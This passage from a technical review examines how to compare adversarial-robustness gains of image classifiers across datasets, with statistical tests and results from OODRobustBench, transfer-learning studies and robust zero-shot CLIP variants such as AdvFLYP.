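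$$D=(m_A-b_A)-(m_B-b_B).$$

If each average comes from $r$ independent runs with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of $D$ is $2s/\sqrt r$, twice that of a single average. With $s = 0.5$ points and three runs, the standard error is almost 0.6 points, so a one-point difference between two gains could easily be chance. With ten runs, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

Pan and Yao's results for weight averaging easily pass this test. The gain is 3.43 points larger on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard error of about 0.14. But as a percentage of the baseline, the gain is slightly larger on Tiny-ImageNet (16%) than on CIFAR-10 (14%). LIET's lead of 0.11 points over PGD with weight averaging on Tiny-ImageNet is about one standard error, so the two are effectively tied.

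Pairing the runs can make the comparison more precise. For each run of the baseline, the researcher trains the new method with the same starting weights, training images and order of batches, then subtracts one result from the other. Any luck that affects both runs equally cancels out. Testing both networks on the same images also cancels the sampling error they share. For an accuracy near 50% on 10,000 test images, each network's sampling error is about half a percentage point.

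For a fair comparison on each dataset, both methods also need the same number of tuning attempts, a similar amount of computation, and a validation set for choosing the settings and when to stop training.

The perturbation budget should be equally hard to defend against on both datasets. Using 8/255 on each doesn't guarantee this, so reporting gains over a range of budgets is safer. For distillation, the teachers should have the same architecture and training method on each dataset, and no outside images unless the baseline uses them too. A teacher's confidence can turn a gain into a loss, so it would be wise to try at least two teachers per dataset, one more confident than the other.

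To find the cause of a difference, researchers need to change one property at a time. One design could start from ImageNet and use 10 or 100 classes, 32 or 64 pixels, and 100 or 1,000 images per class, which makes eight training sets. Ten classes with 1,000 images each and 100 classes with 100 each both contain 10,000 images, so the effect of class count can be checked with either the total number of images or the number per class held fixed. Training a baseline and a new method five times on each set takes 80 runs, plus tuning. Each of the five repeats should use a new random choice of classes, the same for both methods, so that the result does not depend on one easy or difficult selection.

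### How many datasets are enough

Winning on three datasets out of three sounds convincing, but a method with no real advantage would do it fairly often. The sign test looks only at whether the method won or lost on each dataset. If wins and losses were equally likely, the chance of at least $w$ wins on $n$ independent datasets would be

$$P=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

| Wins | One-sided value |
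|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 out of 4 | 0.063 |
| 5 out of 5 | 0.031 |
| 4 out of 5 | 0.188 |
| 7 out of 8 | 0.035 |

A method needs at least five datasets to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and with only five it must win on all of them. A value of 0.125 means that three wins are weak evidence about a fourth dataset. The three gains may still be real, since each may be far larger than the variation between seeds. Extra seeds don't strengthen the evidence about a fourth dataset, because nine wins from three seeds on each of three datasets still count as three.

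The calculation also assumes that the datasets are independent, but the common benchmarks are not. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny images, and Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet at lower resolution. CINIC-10, another dataset in *PRBench*, combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images. A method that suits one of these datasets is more likely to suit the related ones. In the extreme case where the method that won on one dataset always won on the other four, five wins would be no more evidence than one, and the value would be 0.5 instead of 0.031.

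A rough correction is possible if the gains on any two datasets have the same correlation $r$. For estimating the average gain, $n$ datasets then carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five datasets are worth about 1.7. Adding a dataset of medical scans would probably teach us more than adding another selection of ImageNet classes.

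Comparing more methods makes it more likely that one will win by luck. If 20 useless methods each had an independent 0.125 chance of winning on all three datasets, at least one would do so 93% of the time. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) describes the Friedman test as a way to compare ranks across several datasets. The test covers all the methods at once, and for Pan and Yao's 20 methods it gives a probability of about 0.001 that the ranks would agree this well by chance. But a few consistently bad methods could produce that result, and the test does not show which method is best.

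In research on wearable sensors, rankings of methods become stable only slowly as datasets are added. *HARENA* (2026) compares networks that recognise human activities from sensor recordings, using 29 datasets and 17 architectures, each of which came within five points of the best on at least one dataset. The median Kendall's tau between the rankings on two single datasets was 0.21, which means that about 40% of pairs of architectures changed order. When each ranking came from an average over five datasets, about one pair in four still changed order between one group of five and another. With 14 datasets in each group, about one in six did.

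## Whether a trained robust model stays robust on new data

A model's lead in robust accuracy can disappear when the same trained models are tested on new images. In one comparison from 2026, a model adversarially trained on ImageNet had robust accuracy eight points higher on ImageNet than a model trained on pictures from the web, but one point lower on average across four other datasets of the same kinds of object. Tests like this apply a finished model to new data, whereas the rankings discussed so far came from retraining each method on each dataset.

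### Three tests of one trained network

| Test | What changes | What it can show about a training method | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | The pictures, but not the classes | Whether its robustness depends on details of the original images | Whether the method would work if trained on another dataset |
| New dataset after fine-tuning | Pictures, classes and some of the weights | Whether the features it produces are useful elsewhere | Where the robustness came from, if the fine-tuning was adversarial too |
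| New dataset, no further training | Pictures and classes | Whether its robustness extends to unfamiliar classes | Whether a low score is due to the training method or to a subject the network never learned |

To measure a gain, the baseline has to take the same test, and some of the experiments below lack one.

### Shifted images with the same classes

*OODRobustBench* (2023) is the largest study of shifted images. Li, Wang and colleagues attacked 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, on 23 kinds of shifted image. Eight of the shifts are new collections of pictures, such as photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes or drawings and sculptures of ImageNet objects. The other 15 corrupt the original test images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. The overall score gives equal weight to the average over the new collections and the average over the corruptions.

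Robust accuracy falls by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and 27 points for ImageNet models at 4/255. The most robust ImageNet network drops from 59.8% to 23.6%.

Robustness on the original test images still predicts robustness on the shifted ones well. For most shifts, a straight line accounts for more than 90% of the variation between models. For CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the published results imply that the line for the overall score is about

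$$r_{\text{shift}}\approx 0.71\,r_{\text{original}}-5.2,$$

with both accuracies in percent. A network with 50% robust accuracy on the original images should therefore have about 30% on shifted ones. A ten-point gain shrinks to about seven, and even a perfectly robust network would reach only about 66%.

Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns because the best networks lose the most percentage points of robust accuracy. But those networks don't always lose the largest share of their robust accuracy. In the paper's main table, the top CIFAR-10 network falls by 26 points and keeps 63% of its robust accuracy, while the bottom one falls by 18 points and keeps 58%.

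The 20 networks in that table rank in almost the same order on the shifted images as on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A high correlation is easy to get here because their robust accuracies on the original images range widely, from 43% to 71%. Among the top nine, the correlation falls to 0.73.

Among the CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy on the original images has no evident correlation with robust accuracy on the shifted ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that resistance to attacks correlated only weakly with clean accuracy on new photographs, after accounting for each model's original accuracy.

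Some gains carry over to shifted images better than others. Adding generated images to the training of a large WideResNet raised its robust accuracy by 9.0 points on the original CIFAR-10 images and by 6.9 points on the shifted ones, slightly more than the line predicts. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of distortions to the training images, raised a smaller WideResNet's robust accuracy by 2.7 points on the original images but only 0.6 on the shifted ones. Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training image, raised it by 0.9 points on the original images but lowered it by 0.5 on the shifted ones. Differences this small could be chance, which is also a reason not to expect a one-point gain to carry over to new images.

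The linear relationship between robustness on the original images and on shifted images does not hold for some shifts, including noise, fog, low contrast, and the drawings and sculptures. On ImageNet, a model with ten more points of robustness on the original images has only about one more point on images with fog. One CIFAR-10 model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other versions of the same method had no such problem, so the cause is probably in that model's training run or settings.

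The fit also depends on which models are included. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 models themselves, using a few closely related methods. When they removed the weaker models, the fit got worse for the shifts where it was already poor, so the models that depart from the fit are mostly strong ones with more varied training. The evidence is still much broader than RobustBench's earlier analysis, which covered 39 models and three shifts, according to the OODRobustBench project page.

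### Distilled students on shifted images

Lee and Chung ran the same benchmark on ResNet-18 students that they had distilled on CIFAR-10 from the overconfident Gowal teacher.

| Student | Robust accuracy, original images | Under dataset shift | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 25.87% | 63% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 27.25% | 67% |
| AdaAD | 43.27% | 27.43% | 63% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 44.76% | 30.40% | 68% |
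| SAAD | 50.35% | 35.36% | 70% |

SAAD, which gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain, leads RSLAD by 9.8 points on the original images and by 8.1 on the shifted ones, so it keeps most of its advantage. On both sets, though, much of the lead may come from weight averaging, which this RSLAD student lacks.

This comparison has no TRADES student, so it can't show whether distillation still beats or loses to TRADES on shifted images. Li and colleagues report 31.6% under dataset shift for a TRADES network, but that network is a much larger WideResNet, and the two papers may not have averaged over the same shifts. Under shift, Lee and Chung's ARD student loses about 10 points of clean accuracy, from 84.4% to 73.9%, while a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training in Li and colleagues' results loses about 19, from 83.4% to 64.6%. Two networks this similar should not differ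 so much if they were tested on the same images.

### Clean accuracy after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a network on a new dataset, changing either all the weights or only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* compared robust and standard ImageNet networks after fine-tuning them on 12 datasets. On most of these datasets, the best robust network had higher clean accuracy than the best standard one, even though robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet itself.

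| Dataset | Standard network, last layer retrained | Robust network, last layer retrained | Points gained | Points gained, all layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 21.08 | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 14.21 | 0.98 |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 6.81 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 5.72 | 0.07 |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 3.59 | 0.49 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 2.78 | 1.07 |
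| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | 2.53 | 0.82 |
| Birdsnap | 48.40% | 50.75% | 2.35 | 0.51 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 2.29 | 1.38 |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 0.22 | −0.19 |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The two largest gains are on the CIFAR datasets, probably in large part because of the size of their images. Enlarging CIFAR images to fit an ImageNet network makes the ℓ2 distance between any two of them about seven times as large. A network that is insensitive to small changes then loses little useful information. The best training budgets fit this explanation, with ℓ2 distances of 3.0 for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth as large for the other datasets.

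To test the effect of resolution, the researchers shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The relationship between training budget and clean accuracy then looked almost the same on every dataset as on the CIFAR datasets. Resolution therefore explains much of the difference between datasets in this experiment, although the researchers do not consider the experiment conclusive.

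Weak baselines may also explain part of the CIFAR gains. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, also retrained the last layer of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 and reached 90.49% on CIFAR-10 and 72.84% on CIFAR-100. Measured against those baselines, the gains of the robust networks in the table would be about 5 and 8 points instead of 14 and 21.

Shafahi and colleagues' robust network scored 88.33% and 68.88%, slightly worse than their standard one. They trained it at an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 7.6 on images of this size, so it may have ignored details needed to classify even enlarged CIFAR images. Starting from a robust network can improve clean accuracy, but only if the training budget suits the new dataset.

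### Robust accuracy after fine-tuning

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned networks resist attacks, which those clean accuracies do not measure. They retrained only the last layer, using unattacked images, so any robustness had to come from the original network. They used a 20-step PGD attack to compare these networks with ones adversarially trained on the new dataset itself.

| Original dataset → new dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, last layer retrained | Robust accuracy, adversarial training on new dataset | Share |
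|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 17.70% | 45.84% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 11.63% | 22.76% | 51% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 22.66% | 53.11% | 43% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 15.21% | 29.54% | 51% |

Starting from a standard network gave robust accuracy of at most 0.05%, so the third column is also the gain in points from starting with a robust network. CIFAR-10 gains more points, but CIFAR-100 comes closer to what adversarial training would achieve. The ImageNet rows use a smaller budget and enlarged images, so they aren't directly comparable with the CIFAR rows.

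In another experiment, Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into two halves of 50 classes and adversarially trained a network on one half. After they retrained its last layer, its robust accuracy was 25.16% on the half used for adversarial training and 15.86% on the other. Both halves have the same number of classes, image resolution and number of images per class, so the new classes alone seem to lower robust accuracy by about nine percentage points.

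Retraining too many layers of a robust network on clean images destroys its robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last few blocks of a robust CIFAR network on clean images from its own dataset, robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but it suddenly collapsed as they retrained more blocks. The networks that gain clean accuracy when all their layers are retrained may therefore have little robustness left.

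The better way to get a robust model for a new dataset depends on how much data is available. Shafahi and colleagues started from the robust ImageNet network and varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. With very few images, retraining only the last layer gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the new images. With more images, adversarially fine-tuning the ImageNet network gave a more robust model.

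### New datasets without further training

CLIP can classify images from a new dataset without retraining. It converts an image and phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into lists of numbers, and chooses the class whose phrase matches the image most closely. Without a defence, it is very vulnerable to attack. The usual remedy, as in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), is to train its image encoder further on attacked ImageNet images. The model is then attacked on other datasets to test whether it stays robust. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested robust versions of CLIP on 13 datasets and found that they kept far more accuracy under attack than the original, but lost some accuracy on unattacked images.

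In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced ImageNet with a million captioned pictures from the web. The table gives the results of their best version, AdvFLYP, under AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255. The last column compares it with TeCoA, the basic method that trains on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain over TeCoA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
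| STL-10 | 10 | 92.09% | 78.50% | 3.64 |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 84.40% | 72.47% | 4.13 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 77.44% | 61.31% | 3.10 |
| Pets | 37 | 83.89% | 59.88% | −0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 75.76% | 50.15% | 14.76 |
| Flowers | 102 | 57.67% | 37.81% | 8.91 |
| Food | 101 | 69.48% | 37.53% | 12.28 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 57.26% | 34.44% | 5.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 46.91% | 25.99% | 8.04 |
| Textures | 47 | 36.54% | 24.95% | 4.10 |
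| Cars | 196 | 48.10% | 24.61% | 12.78 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 24.43% | 11.46% | −1.65 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 16.80% | 5.73% | 1.23 |
| Country211 (where a photo was taken) | 211 | 11.00% | 3.46% | 0.86 |

Clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.98 across the 14 datasets. This is partly because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. But the share of clean accuracy retained under attack also rises with clean accuracy, with a correlation of 0.86. AdvFLYP retains 85% of its clean accuracy on STL-10 and 31% on Country211. The original CLIP's clean accuracy, which can be measured before any robust training, predicts AdvFLYP's robust accuracy nearly as well (0.95).

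The number of classes predicts very little, with a correlation of −0.15. The three datasets with ten classes range from 11% to 79%. In two pairs of closely related datasets, the one with more classes does score lower (CIFAR-100 below CIFAR-10, and Caltech-256 below Caltech-101), but its clean accuracy is also lower.

Resolution does not reliably predict robust accuracy among the ten-class datasets either. Robust accuracy is 50% on CIFAR-10 at 32 × 32, 11% on EuroSAT at 64 × 64 and 79% on STL-10 at 96 × 96. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have nearly the same classes, so higher resolution may account for some of the gap between them. Most of the other datasets contain ordinary photographs of varying sizes, so this is a weak test of resolution.

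However, AdvFLYP's gain over TeCoA correlates only weakly with AdvFLYP's clean accuracy (rank correlation 0.21) and with the number of classes (0.17). The gain tends to be largest on datasets of medium difficulty, much as extra training data helped most in the middle of Prach and Lampert's curve. Pets is an exception, possibly because ImageNet includes many dog breeds, which gives TeCoA an advantage there.

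The training images matter too. Xing and colleagues also compared AdvFLYP under a PGD attack with PMG-AFT, a stronger method that trains on ImageNet. The results are at the start of this section.

| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | PMG-AFT | AdvFLYP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.42% | 31.15% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures) | 40.95% | 42.45% |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 25.07% | 25.36% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 9.61% | 10.72% |
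| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen to be difficult) | 3.01% | 4.04% |

PMG-AFT's lead on ImageNet seems to come from familiarity with that dataset. Its clean accuracy there is 61.74%, higher than the original CLIP's 59.75%, while on the other four collections it is lower than CLIP's. The straight line from *OODRobustBench*, which would have predicted a lead for PMG-AFT on the shifted images, comes from models that share a training dataset and may not hold between models trained on different images.

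Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, also attacked earlier robust versions of CLIP on ImageNet's parent categories, such as "equine" for horses and zebras. The encoders did poorly, even though these categories are coarser and fewer than the original classes. Less familiar category names may be part of the reason, since CLIP relies on the name to recognise the class.

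The choice of attack can overturn such comparisons. The TGA-ZSR method averaged 37.93% accuracy over Xing and colleagues' 14 datasets under PGD, better than TeCoA's 33.77%, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, about the same as CLIP with no defence.

Even the more reliable results apply only to very small perturbations. AdvFLYP's average robust accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 37.74% at 1/255 to 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet. Its average gain over TeCoA also shrinks, from 5.6 points to 1.5.
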